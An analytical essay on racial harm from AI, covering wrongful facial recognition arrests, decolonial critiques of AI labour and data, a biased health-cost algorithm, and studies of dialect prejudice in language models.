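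Kimberlee Williams's case shows how little anyone may know about a facial recognition match. A bank investigator emailed a picture of a fraudster to a national list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran it through facial recognition and sent back Williams's name. The investigator didn't tell the police who had run the search or how, and didn't mention facial recognition at all in two of the three Maryland counties involved. The police then kept it from the court when they applied for a warrant. Williams spent six months in jail and lost her job. Defendants who never learn that software picked them out are unlikely to appear on lists of wrongful arrests like the ACLU's, so the true number is probably higher.

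When the ACLU knew of only seven cases, nearly all the victims were Black. Most still are, but Kimberlee Williams is white, and so is Dillon, as Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes. Higher error rates for Black faces could explain this majority, but so could more searches for Black suspects or a larger share of Black people in the databases. We can't distinguish these explanations from the sixteen cases because nobody knows how many searches the police ran or whom they were looking for.

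Better software would have spared some of these people, but so would an ordinary check of where they had been. Some authorities have made such checks harder to skip. Under a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, Detroit police can no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a match and a photo line-up, which were all the police had against Dillon. Indiana has passed a similar rule into law, and more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have banned police from using the technology.

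In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against the detective who pursued him. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". According to the complaint, the detective's department already had a policy of treating matches only as leads. A rule protects nobody if officers can ignore it without consequences. The ruling matters because it exposes the detective himself to damages.

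### Separating error from exposure

Suppose the police scan faces with live cameras in two districts with equal populations, making 100,000 scans in Eastside, where most residents are Black, and 20,000 in Westside, where most are white. If the software gives three false alerts per 10,000 scans in Eastside and one per 10,000 in Westside, Eastside gets 30 false alerts and Westside gets 2. Lowering Eastside's error rate to match Westside's would reduce its false alerts to 10.

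| | Scans | False alerts per 10,000 scans | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westside | 20,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Eastside, with biased software | 100,000 | 3 | 30 |
| Eastside, with equal accuracy | 100,000 | 1 | 10 |
| Eastside, with equal accuracy and three times the scans | 300,000 | 1 | 30 |

Equal accuracy removes 20 of Eastside's 30 false alerts, each of which could have led to someone being stopped in the street or put in a cell. Eastside still has five times as many false alerts as Westside, because the police still scan there five times as often. Improving accuracy further for everyone would lower both numbers without changing the ratio.

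The last row shows how the gain could disappear. If the police trust the new software and triple their scanning in Eastside, the number of false alerts returns to 20. Cutting the error rate to a third doesn't reduce the number of false alerts if the police use the software three times as much.

In a database search, by contrast, the people at risk of a false match are those whose photographs the police already hold. Because software mostly confuses people who belong to the same group, Grother calculates false matches within each group by multiplying the number of searches for its members, the rate at which the software confuses them, and the number of their photographs in the database. If the police searched for twice as many Black suspects and also held twice as many Black people's photographs, false matches among Black people would quadruple with no change in the software. Britain's database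 consists of photographs taken in custody, so heavy policing in the past raises the risk in later searches, much as it supplies data for predictive policing software.

Accuracy can still be the larger factor. In Grother's own example, a database holds 20,000 photographs from one group and 80,000 from another, and the police run 1,000 searches per group for people who are not in the database. The software confuses two members of the smaller group once in 100,000 comparisons and two members of the larger group once in 10 million. The smaller group gets 1,000 × 20,000 ÷ 100,000 = 200 false matches, and the larger group gets 1,000 × 80,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 8. If the smaller group had the larger group's error rate, it would get 2 false matches instead of 200.

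In the British test, the false match rate for Black people was about 140 times the rate for white people. A difference in policing would have to be enormous to matter more than that. More accurate software would therefore remove almost all of the disparity in harm, so the case for it is very strong for this database. Accuracy made less difference in the two districts, where the software was only three times worse for one group.

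The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for shoplifters, and its staff confronted customers over false matches and searched an 11-year-old girl. According to the Federation of American Scientists, US regulators found higher false match rates in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities, and banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. More accurate software would have helped the girl, but the ban also stopped the scanning of the many customers whom the system had not misidentified.

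Counting false alerts leaves those customers out. New York's lantern laws intruded on people whether or not anyone stopped them. If a face scan is also an intrusion in itself, then Eastside has 100,000 intrusions both before and after the repair.

### Inclusion or refusal

Dancy and Saucier object to the usual lesson of *Gender Shades*, that developers should add more Black faces to their data. They warn that fairer systems "may only exacerbate the routinized surveillance" of Black people. They use Browne's word "un-visible" for people whom a system detects but does not treat as fully human. In their view, software that recognises a Black woman perfectly can leave her as un-visible as software that fails to, because it becomes part of the same policing.

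Others had already refused to help make facial recognition more accurate for Black people. In a 2017 essay, the programmer Nabil Hassein argued against including Black people in facial recognition, because he expected those in power to use it against them. The writer Zoé Samudzi argued in 2019 that making Black people equally visible to such software would not be progress.

The British case is this side's best evidence. According to the *Summary*, the government commissioned its test of the national database "alongside work to significantly increase" facial recognition searching. Measuring the bias and expanding the searches were parts of one programme. This doesn't show that better accuracy causes more surveillance, since the government might have expanded the searches anyway. A better test would compare the number of searches before and after police forces switch to a fairer algorithm.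 Dancy and Saucier offer no such figures and argue instead from the history of how institutions have treated Black people.

The larger racial gap in facial recognition errors is in false matches, which lead the police to the wrong Black person. Someone who fears the police could reasonably want software that missed Black faces to stay inaccurate, since it might shield people from them, but false matches offer no such protection. Opponents of facial recognition therefore have good reason to want it banned or limited, but little reason to want it left inaccurate while the police go on using it.

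Supporters of accuracy and auditing can point to people who lost months of their lives. They can also show that the problem is fixable, since some algorithms have no detectable racial gap, and a higher threshold removed the gap in London's system. But their case depends on the police choosing the better algorithm and the higher threshold, and British forces resisted when doing so gave them fewer leads. Legal limits address that weakness better than testing does. A rule that requires independent evidence before an arrest protects people from a false match regardless of their race or the quality of the software.

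Buolamwini and Gebru called for monitoring both the accuracy of facial recognition systems and how police use them. They noted that a group can be scarce in test data and still be a frequent target of the technology. They cited a 2016 investigation that found police were more likely to stop African Americans and to run facial recognition searches on them.

Evidence on crime complicates the argument for refusal. The British government calls its database search a key tool for identifying suspects, but the *Summary* gives no figures on crimes solved. In a 2024 study of 268 American cities, the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues found that police use of facial recognition was associated with lower rates of homicide and other serious violence, and not with wider racial gaps in arrests for violence. An earlier study by Johnson and others had linked the technology to a wider racial gap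 in arrests overall. Both findings can be true if police also use it for lesser offences. However, cities decide when to adopt the technology, and they may be changing their policing in other ways at the same time.

If facial recognition does prevent killings, many of the people it saves will be Black, because Black Americans are far more likely than white Americans to be victims of homicide. Supporters of a ban should then take into account the deaths that the technology would have prevented. But the possible benefit comes from searching for suspects after serious crimes, and it does little to justify scanning everyone who walks down a street.

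Black Americans are divided over police use of facial recognition. In a 2019 survey by the Pew Research Center, 43 per cent of Black adults trusted the police to use it responsibly, compared with 61 per cent of white adults. The question did not distinguish between uses that people may feel differently about. A woman might want the police to use it to find the man who robbed her, as Marie Van Brittan Brown wanted a camera at her own front door, and still object to having her face scanned on the way to work.

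## What do decolonial critics say is colonial about AI?

Decolonial critics say that companies in a few rich countries take data, labour and minerals from the rest of the world on unequal terms, then sell back software designed for their own societies. Some regard this as a new form of colonialism. Others prefer "coloniality", because the empires have gone but their ranking of peoples remains. The dispute over facial recognition is mostly about how governments treat their own residents, who can at least vote or sue, whereas a Kenyan whose work or data goes to a company in San Francisco has fewer ways to object.

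### Oppression, exploitation and dispossession

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, sort the cases into algorithmic oppression, exploitation and dispossession. Two of the three researchers worked at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company. They define historical colonialism by the seizure of territory, the exploitation of nature and labour, and direct control of a society's institutions, and then look for similar features in present-day technology.

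Algorithmic oppression occurs when automated systems extend one group's unjust treatment of another, as when hate speech software marks Black vernacular as toxic. Such software clearly does harm, but the people who build it may live in the same city as the people it silences. Mohamed and colleagues connect the example to colonialism only through the general history of racism.

Mohamed and colleagues' main example of exploitation is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tried out its tools in two former colonies, during Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election. They say the company chose these countries partly for their weak data protection laws and meant to use the tools later in American and British elections. They call this "ethics dumping", the export of practices that would be unacceptable at home, and compare it with medical experiments in British colonies.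 Nigeria could have been a testing ground for the 2016 American presidential campaign, but Kenya could not, because it voted nine months after that election, in August 2017.

Dispossession happens when rules concentrate power, assets or rights among a few. India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on international data flows at the 2019 G20 summit in Osaka because they thought it neglected their interests. Their refusal supports the complaint that rich countries write the rules. It also shows that poorer countries can now refuse to sign, which they could not have done as colonies.

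### Is taking data like taking land?

The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argue in *Making data colonialism liveable* (2019) that companies now take data much as empires took land. They say the methods and scale have changed, but the aim is still to acquire "territory" and resources from which capital can extract value.

Mollema (2024), in *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, lists the four parts of colonialism that Couldry and Mejias work with: the taking of resources, unequal relations that secure the taking, an unequal division of the proceeds, and an ideology that justifies it all. A free map app could fit all four. It records where people go, on terms they can't negotiate. The company keeps the advertising money and describes the records as a by-product that would otherwise go to waste, much as colonisers declared inhabited land empty.

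The comparison has an obvious weakness. When a settler takes a farmer's field, the farmer can no longer grow food there. Someone who uses the map app loses privacy and some control over what others do with the record of her movements, but she still has the map and still knows where she went. Couldry and Mejias partly answer this objection in another article, *Data Colonialism*, where they point out that data, unlike oil, does not occur in nature. Companies have to arrange daily life so that it leaves a trace, and in doing so they take some control over how people live. That loss is serious, but it is more like surveillance than the seizure of a field.

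Data colonialism also happens to everyone. Muldoon and Wu explain in *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power* (2023) that Couldry and Mejias think the main winners are technology elites in the United States and China, and that the old divisions between North and South matter less than they did. On this view, a London banker with a smartphone is colonised along with a Kenyan farmer. Muldoon and Wu also report Mumford's objection that the theory neglects the treatment of European knowledge as universal, which was the main concern of writers such as Quijano. The objection is a little harsh, because in *Making data colonialism liveable* Couldry and Mejias do compare the authority that people give to Big Data with the colonisers' belief that the West's reason was superior.

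### From the mine to the chatbot

Muldoon and Wu place AI in what Quijano called the colonial matrix of power, which covers control of the economy, political authority, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. They focus on the economy and knowledge.

Muldoon and Wu argue that the people closest to the minerals in AI's supply chain often get the least value from them, as they did under colonial trade. Africa produces 60 per cent of the world's tantalum, a metal used in electronics, and mining in the Democratic Republic of Congo has polluted water and damaged ecosystems. Factories in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea are more likely to do the refining and assembly. The best-paid software jobs are in rich Western countries, while people in India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Indonesia and the Philippines do much of the data labelling.

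Taiwan and South Korea were Japanese colonies until 1945, and their companies now make many of the world's most advanced chips. A former colony can therefore move to a profitable place in the supply chain. Anyone who argues that the colonial division of labour simply persists needs to explain how these two did it.

On knowledge, Muldoon and Wu point to ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that researchers around the world have used to train and test image recognition. About 45 per cent of its images came from the United States, and about 1 per cent each from China and India. A program trained on them will learn what a kitchen or a wedding looks like largely from American examples. Adding photographs from other countries would help, but Muldoon and Wu think the larger problem is the belief that one collection could represent the world.

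### Imported systems in Africa

In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, Birhane (2020) argues that corporations are driving a new colonialism by offering software as the solution to social problems, whereas governments drove the old one by force. In 2016 Facebook announced that it was using satellite images to map population density across most of Africa. Birhane objects that the company gave itself the authority to decide what counts as knowledge about the continent's people, and justified this with talk of humanitarian aid.

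She also argues that imported tools may solve the wrong problem. In rich countries, doctors use mammograms to find breast cancer early. A study she cites found that mammograms were not effective at reducing deaths in sub-Saharan Africa, where patients tend to be younger, see a doctor later and have fewer treatments available. Self-examination and clinical examination serve these patients better. The study isn't about AI, but it shows how a program that read mammograms perfectly could still be a poor purchase for a hospital in the region.

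Birhane's harshest criticism is of digital lending. Apps use a borrower's browsing history and location to decide whether to lend, and two of the most prominent in Kenya, Branch and Tala, operate from California. She thinks such lenders profit by keeping poor people in debt, and quotes a comparison with colonial mines. But her figures for Safaricom, a Kenyan phone company, suggest that the Kenyan government is a partner in whatever exploitation there is. The government held 35 per cent of the company, Britain's Vodafone 40 per cent, and mainly wealthy foreign investors the rest. If Safaricom paid out its whole 2019 profit of $620 million in proportion, about $217 million went to the Kenyan state.

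Birhane also reports that Nigeria imports 90 per cent of its software, which she says leaves local developers making add-ons for foreign products. Much of Europe relies on American software too, so dependence alone doesn't make a country a colony. But a poor country may find it much harder to build an alternative.

### What Kenyan workers did for OpenAI

The critics' best-documented example is data labelling. Perrigo (2023) investigated one labelling project for *TIME* in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, using payslips, internal documents and interviews with four of the workers.

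OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was trained on hundreds of billions of words from the internet, and it sometimes produced violent, sexist or racist text. OpenAI wanted a second program to detect such text, and needed labelled examples to train it. From November 2021 it sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco firm with staff in Kenya. About three dozen workers, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, read and labelled the passages. Three of them told Perrigo that they were expected to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Sama said the target was 70. Some passages were over 1,000 words long.

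| | US dollars per hour |
|---|---|
| Junior labeller, after tax | 1.32 to 1.44 |
| Senior worker who checked labels, after tax | up to 2.00 |
| Sama's own figure for its workers, after tax | 1.46 to 3.74 |
| Minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi | 1.52 |
| OpenAI's payment to Sama | 12.50 |

Kenya had no universal minimum wage, so Perrigo compared the labellers' pay with the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi. By his figures, a junior labeller took home 5 to 13 per cent less. The real gap was probably smaller, because minimum wages are normally stated before tax. Labellers therefore earned roughly a receptionist's minimum wage for much more disturbing work. They took home between a tenth and a sixth of what OpenAI paid Sama, which said that its fee also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and supervisors.

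All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene of sexual abuse he had read. They described counselling as rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that therapists were available at any time, one to one or in groups, and OpenAI said it had understood that workers could refuse material without penalty. Four interviews are too few to show how many of the three dozen workers were harmed, but this kind of harm is hardly surprising given what they had to read.

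Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early. It said that OpenAI had asked for images in illegal categories as part of a separate project. OpenAI called this a miscommunication. Workers said their managers also blamed bad publicity about Sama's work for Facebook. When Sama told staff that it wanted to protect them from such material, they answered that the job was how they provided for their families. Most moved to other work and lost the monthly bonus of about $70 that they had received for explicit content, on top of a basic salary of $170. Others lost their jobs.

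Workman and Dancy cite Perrigo for the claim that these workers helped build a "GPT-4 dataset" containing everything ChatGPT draws on. His report does not support this and never mentions GPT-4. The workers' labels trained the detector, which OpenAI built into ChatGPT to catch abusive text before users saw it. OpenAI said the work also helped remove such text from training data. Even if the workers had labeled 100,000 passages averaging 1,000 words, the total would be 100 million words, at most a thousandth of the text GPT-3 was trained on. Workman and Dancy's complaint that OpenAI faced no real consequences doesn't depend on this claim, but the mistake could lead readers to think that Kenyans wrote or assembled the text ChatGPT was trained on.

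Workers have since organised. Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* says Perrigo's earlier investigation of Sama's work for Facebook led to a lawsuit in Kenya and a successful vote to form a union. In July 2023 four people who had worked on the OpenAI project petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate their conditions. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that former Facebook moderators could sue Meta, Facebook's owner, in Kenyan courts, which Meta had disputed. The court did not decide whether the moderators' claims were true.

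### The same work in America

*From Plantations to Platforms* (Akanegbu, 2026), a review for the research institute Data & Society, describes data workers in the United States who label data, moderate content and sometimes pose as an AI system so that it appears automatic. Many are temporary workers or subcontractors with little say over how they work.

Akanegbu looks to slavery for a precedent. An enslaved worker could clean about one pound of cotton a day by hand, and Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 could clean fifty. The machine saved labour at one step, but it made cotton so profitable that planters grew far more of it and exploited enslaved people more intensely. The example shows that higher productivity doesn't necessarily help workers. It doesn't show that AI will have the same effect, because enslaved people, unlike today's workers, couldn't quit.

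The review's figures on current jobs are harder to interpret. In September 2025, 7.5 per cent of Black women in the American workforce were unemployed, against 4.4 per cent of the workforce as a whole. Akanegbu notes that many women of colour hold clerical jobs, which are especially exposed to automation, but also that Black women have consistently had higher unemployment, so the gap can't be entirely due to AI. Isolating AI's effect would require comparing clerical jobs with jobs that AI can't yet do.

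### Is "colonial" the right word?

The technology press was using the word by 2022, when *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* (Hao, 2022) introduced a series on "AI colonialism". The Kenyan project does have some colonial features. Most of the money went to foreign companies, the workers had little bargaining power, and people in California decided what the labels meant. One worker asked OpenAI how to label a story in which a character's consent was unclear, and there is no reply in the document where she asked.

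The AI industry lacks the conquest, settlement and formal rule of historical colonialism. British officials in colonial Kenya taxed people's huts, which forced many to earn cash by working on settlers' farms. OpenAI can't tax anyone, and Sama's staff could resign, although poverty made that hard. Kwet comes closest to identifying a role for state power. He treats American technology companies as part of an American empire, and reports that a US intelligence agency recorded phone calls in the Bahamas and Afghanistan and kept them for thirty days. This is foreign control by a government, and it doesn't show that a company buying data labels governs anyone.

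Critics who speak of coloniality can fairly reply that they never claimed colonial rule was still in place, but this makes their claim easier to satisfy. If any unequal relationship between a rich country and a former colony counts as coloniality, we learn little about AI by applying the word to it.

Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang make a different criticism in *Decolonization Is Not a Metaphor* (2012). They argue that decolonisation means returning land and life to Indigenous peoples, and that using the word for other improvements lets settlers feel innocent while keeping the land. By their standard, a laboratory in California would not be decolonising if it changed its training data but returned no land.

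Mohamed and colleagues distinguish ending colonial rule over territory from undoing colonial ways of thinking and organising, and say they are concerned with the second. This clarifies what they mean but would hardly satisfy Tuck and Yang. A better reply is that colonised people have long used "decolonisation" more broadly. Mollema recounts that the Kenyan writer Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o popularised the term in the 1980s for centring people's minds on their own languages and cultures. Parts of the AI supply chain also literally involve land, such as mining, which Muldoon and Wu report has brought more violence against Indigenous communities.

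The Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò also wants to use the word "decolonisation" more narrowly, but for the sake of African agency. In *Against Decolonisation* (2022), he accepts it for the winning of self-government but objects when scholars apply it to ideas and institutions merely because they arrived with Europeans. Africans have adopted, rejected and reworked many of these for their own reasons, and he thinks calling them colonial treats Africans as if they had always been passive.

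Táíwò's book isn't about AI, but his objection fits some of what Birhane writes. She describes some enthusiasts, African and foreign, as "only too willing to blindly adopt" anything based on data. But a Kenyan health minister who buys an American system may have thought about it carefully. Elsewhere Birhane gives African choices more credit, praising a Kenyan researcher, Wayua, whose team built a program that detects early disease in cassava plants. She says she rejects the business model of the big technology monopolies, not AI or even Western AI. She can reply to the objection that choosing freely is difficult when one foreign company controls the infrastructure. The Sama workers who wanted to keep their jobs had made a reasonable choice, but their employer could still have treated them badly.

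An economist might explain most of these facts without mentioning colonialism. Companies send work where wages are low and regulation is weak, and workers with few alternatives accept poor terms. This also explains why American subcontractors do similar work. The five Asian countries where so many labellers live are all former colonies, but so are most low-wage countries, so this does little to support the critics' explanation over the economist's. One could test whether companies treat workers in former colonies worse by comparing them with workers in equally poor countries that Europeans never ruled for long, such as Nepal. Neither Mohamed and colleagues nor Muldoon and Wu make that comparison.

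The critics answer that the economist takes low wages and weak regulation for granted, when colonial rule helped to produce both. Mohamed and colleagues cite research that ties present-day inequality to past colonial activity. An account of Kenyan poverty would be hard to give without that history, but the same history also applies to Kenyan flower farms. That history shows that AI companies benefit from what colonialism left behind, which is a weaker claim than saying AI is itself a form of colonialism.

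### Colonised countries and Black people

Decolonial critics usually start from relations between countries, and their examples include Māori families and Indian data workers as well as Africans. Dancy and Saucier instead focus on Blackness, because they find anti-Blackness throughout social systems.

The difference affects whom each critique covers. If the United States is the centre and poorer countries are the edge, Black Americans live at the centre, and the discrimination they face is left out. Akanegbu's review, which draws on the history of American slavery and racial capitalism, covers that discrimination. Mollema includes Black Americans by allowing for oppressed "Souths" inside rich countries, but "South" then no longer refers to a geographic region.

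The two approaches also suggest different explanations of what happened in Nairobi. Sama employs people in India as well as Kenya. If Sama gave both groups equally disturbing material, similar support and similar pay by local standards, the difference between rich and poor countries would be enough to explain how the workers were treated. If it sent the worst material to Kenyans when Indians could have done the work at the same cost, anti-Blackness would be a more plausible explanation.

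In Johannesburg the approaches overlap. Birhane reports that software used by the surveillance company Vumacam flags mostly Black people, often manual workers such as builders, for "unusual behaviour". Most South Africans are Black, so we would need to know who walks past the cameras before calling the proportion unfair. Vumacam is a South African company, so foreign control explains little. The flagging resembles policing under apartheid, when the police could stop a Black worker in a white suburb and demand to see a pass.

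## Where does racial harm from AI begin, and how could one tell?

Racial harm from AI usually has several causes, from faults in the software to inequalities much older than computers. Researchers can often tell which causes matter in a particular case by changing one and checking whether the harm shrinks. This shows what could be fixed to reduce the harm, which may not be what first caused it. The cameras in Johannesburg might flag fewer Black builders if Vumacam changed its software, even if the suspicion of Black workers goes back to apartheid.

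### A chain of causes

Suppose a hospital uses software to pick patients for extra nursing, and the software passes over Black patients who are sicker than the white patients it picks. The table lists six explanations, starting with the one closest to the software.

| Where the harm begins | What went wrong at the hospital | Repair that should work |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The software learned poorly from good records | A larger model or more training |
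| The dataset | The records leave out or misdescribe Black patients | Fuller and more accurate records |
| The choice of what to predict | The software predicts something other than illness | A different target |
| The institution | Managers ration nursing badly, or doctors follow the score without thinking | New rules for staff, or no software |
| Social inequality | Black patients are poorer and get less care | Money, clinics and fair treatment |
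| The definition of the human | People take Black suffering less seriously | A change in whom people regard as fully human |

Each cause can produce the one above it. People who care less about Black patients may tolerate worse clinics, worse clinics keep less complete records, and software trained on those records makes worse predictions. All six explanations can therefore be true at once, and someone who blames the definition of the human can still expect that giving the software a better target to predict would help. The explanations conflict only if that person also claims that technical repairs will fail, or move the harm elsewhere, until the definition changes.

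Records alone can't settle such a dispute. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, give the example of work visa applications. If members of one religion get fewer visas, officials may be discriminating against that religion or against a country where it is common. Either could produce the same records. An experiment can separate the two, for instance by sending officials two applications that differ only in religion. But Kusner and Loftus warn that few parts of a person's ethnicity are as easy to vary as a name, so experiments can underestimate discrimination.

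### What papers and news reports blame

Smith and colleagues recorded the causes and remedies named in 91 research papers and 28 media sources on generative AI and Black communities. Fifty-five papers named biased training data as a cause and 30 named no cause, so at most six named only other causes. In 78 papers, the remedy was technical reform, such as better datasets and benchmarks. Twenty-five media sources named systemic bias, meaning the present policies and habits of organisations, and 21 named historical bias. Smith and colleagues conclude that researchers don't look for causes beyond the dataset, and that this limits their remedies to the dataset too.

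One of Smith and colleagues' own examples weakens this conclusion. It is a paper's explanation that image models learn from web data containing "human-created content reflecting existing social biases", which traces the bias past the dataset to the society that produced it. Smith and colleagues give almost the same explanation when they illustrate historical bias with a model that repeats old ideas about men's and women's jobs because its training data reflected them. They may have judged the papers more strictly than the news. After a trial on five papers, only one researcher coded each of the others, so nobody independently checked the borderline cases.

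Their figures on regulation are inconsistent. They write that no empirical paper recommended it, but their summary table lists five that did. Either way, media sources called for regulation more often, since five papers are about 5 per cent of the total and 13 of the 28 media sources called for it.

Some journalists named a deeper cause and still recommended technical repairs. Of the 28 media sources, 12 called for developers to build AI differently and 25 named systemic bias, so at least nine did both. The two newest sources on the damage that data centres do to Black neighbourhoods proposed no remedy. These counts show what writers believe about the causes of harm, and someone would have to try the repairs to find out whether those beliefs are right.

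### A health algorithm with the wrong target

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied real software like that in the hospital example. American health systems used it to choose patients for programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools cover roughly 200 million people a year.

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from a large academic hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3 per cent qualified automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify.

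The software did not use race, and it accurately predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. Care for Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median score). But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, so an accurate forecast of their costs understated how ill they were.

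Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's own data, changing only the target. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| Target | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
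| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients among those selected for the programme. The patients selected this way accounted for more of the illness but less of the hospital's spending, which matters to managers who run the programme partly to save money.

The study's best-known figures come from a different calculation. Obermeyer and colleagues kept the original scores but replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the proportion of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The increase measures the size of the disparity, and a hospital shouldn't expect the same gain from changing what the algorithm predicts.

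The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

The repair needed no new training method or kind of record. The hospital could not have relied on its doctors to correct the scores. They reviewed many of the patients before enrolment, and 19.2 per cent of those enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 per cent, and chance could easily explain the difference. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9 per cent.

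The cost gap had social causes. All the patients had insurance, but poorer people can find it hard to get transport, time off work or child care. Distrust and doctors' prejudices can also keep Black patients from getting care. In one trial that Obermeyer and colleagues cite, Black patients accepted more preventive care when the researchers had randomly assigned them a Black doctor. The new target changed none of this, but the software still became much better at finding sick Black patients, so a technical repair can work even while social inequality remains.

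The new target probably still understates what some Black patients need, because someone who rarely sees a doctor has fewer recorded illnesses as well as smaller bills. The study also doesn't report whether the change made anyone healthier. The $1,801 gap remains, and a programme for the sickest few per cent of patients can do little about it.

A follower of Wynter might say that a whole industry used money to measure need because Man2 is an economic creature. The developers had more ordinary reasons, since insurance claims record costs well and the programme was partly meant to save money. When the manufacturer saw the results, it confirmed them and helped look for a solution. It would probably have resisted more if a low regard for Black patients had kept cost as the target. Wynter's theory is more useful for explaining why the company apparently hadn't compared the health of Black and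 white patients before outsiders did.

### Prejudice that models don't voice

Developers of language models have no single target they could replace in this way. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested how such models judge speakers of African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in the dialect, each with a translation into standard American English. For example, "I be so happy" in one tweet became "I am so happy". They put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says this tends to be" and compared the probabilities the model gave to words like "lazy" and "intelligent". They repeated the test with unrelated tweets in the two dialects and got broadly similar results.

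Researchers tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The words the models linked to African American English were more negative than the words Americans chose to describe African Americans in any of a series of studies going back to 1933. But when a prompt explicitly mentioned African Americans, the strongest associations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive, such as "brilliant".

In simulated decisions, the language models tended to match speakers of African American English with jobs such as cook or guard, and speakers of standard English with jobs such as professor or psychologist. In imaginary trials where a defendant's text was the only evidence, they convicted speakers of African American English 68.7 per cent of the time and speakers of standard English 62.1 per cent. In murder cases, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7 per cent of the first group and 22.8 per cent of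 the second. Courts don't decide cases this way, so the figures don't measure how many real defendants would be harmed. But they show that a model can treat people differently by race even when their race isn't stated.

Hofmann and colleagues also tested two common remedies, larger models and human feedback (tuning a model on people's judgements of its answers), and neither worked. Larger models processed the dialect better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback, expressed more favourable open stereotypes than GPT-3, which wasn't, but its hidden stereotypes were about as strong and as negative.

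Hofmann and colleagues trace the prejudice to web text, including parodies of how Black people speak, and to how developers handle that text and train models on it. Developers know about open racism, so they filter it out and train against it, but the common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. Hofmann and colleagues compare this with the United States after the civil rights movement, when many white people stopped expressing racist views but kept acting on them. If this explanation is right, human feedback failed partly because nobody had used it against this prejudice, and it might work if somebody did.

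### What happened with newer models

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tried to correct the bias more directly. They first asked Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model to rate the same pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. The African American English versions again scored lower on intelligence and politeness and higher on aggression. The gap was wider when a model was given both versions together, as it might be when ranking job applicants.

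The gap also widened when the prompt named the dialect. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts Hofmann's result, but Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as a group, whereas Kondapally and colleagues labelled a particular tweet as African American English. Developers may have trained a model not to insult Black people without training it to respect how some of them write.

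To close the gap between the two versions of a tweet, Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama to give both the score it had given the standard one. This narrowed the gap on some traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but worked less consistently when it rated them side by side. All three models date from 2024, so the study doesn't show how the strongest models of late 2026 behave.

Training data may explain part of the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of the documents in major datasets, and that developers' filters remove a disproportionate amount of it. But adding more text in the dialect may not fix this, because the larger models in Hofmann's study processed the dialect better yet produced harsher judgements of its speakers. Web text that mocks Black speakers would make a model both better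 at processing the dialect and more prejudiced.

In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) extended the test to two Nigerian varieties of English. They asked ten models about possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. The models associated speakers of African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative words than speakers of standard American English, and with different ones. "Shady" rose most for African American neighbours, and "foreign" for Pidgin speakers. The effects were small. Changing the dialect moved the scores only 3 to 51 per cent more than a trivial change, from a person who likes red to one who likes blue. Abdullah and Orji measured the probabilities of words, not decisions about housing.

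Nigerian Standard English, the variety that educated Nigerians use in formal settings, did better than standard American English in the tenant test. Abdullah and Orji argue that anti-Black bias alone can't explain this, because Pidgin speakers are Nigerian too. They add that the models were biased against Nigerian Standard English when judging neighbours and roommates, but this result comes from averaging good and bad words. For roommates, the models linked Nigerian Standard English with fewer bad qualities and slightly more good ones.

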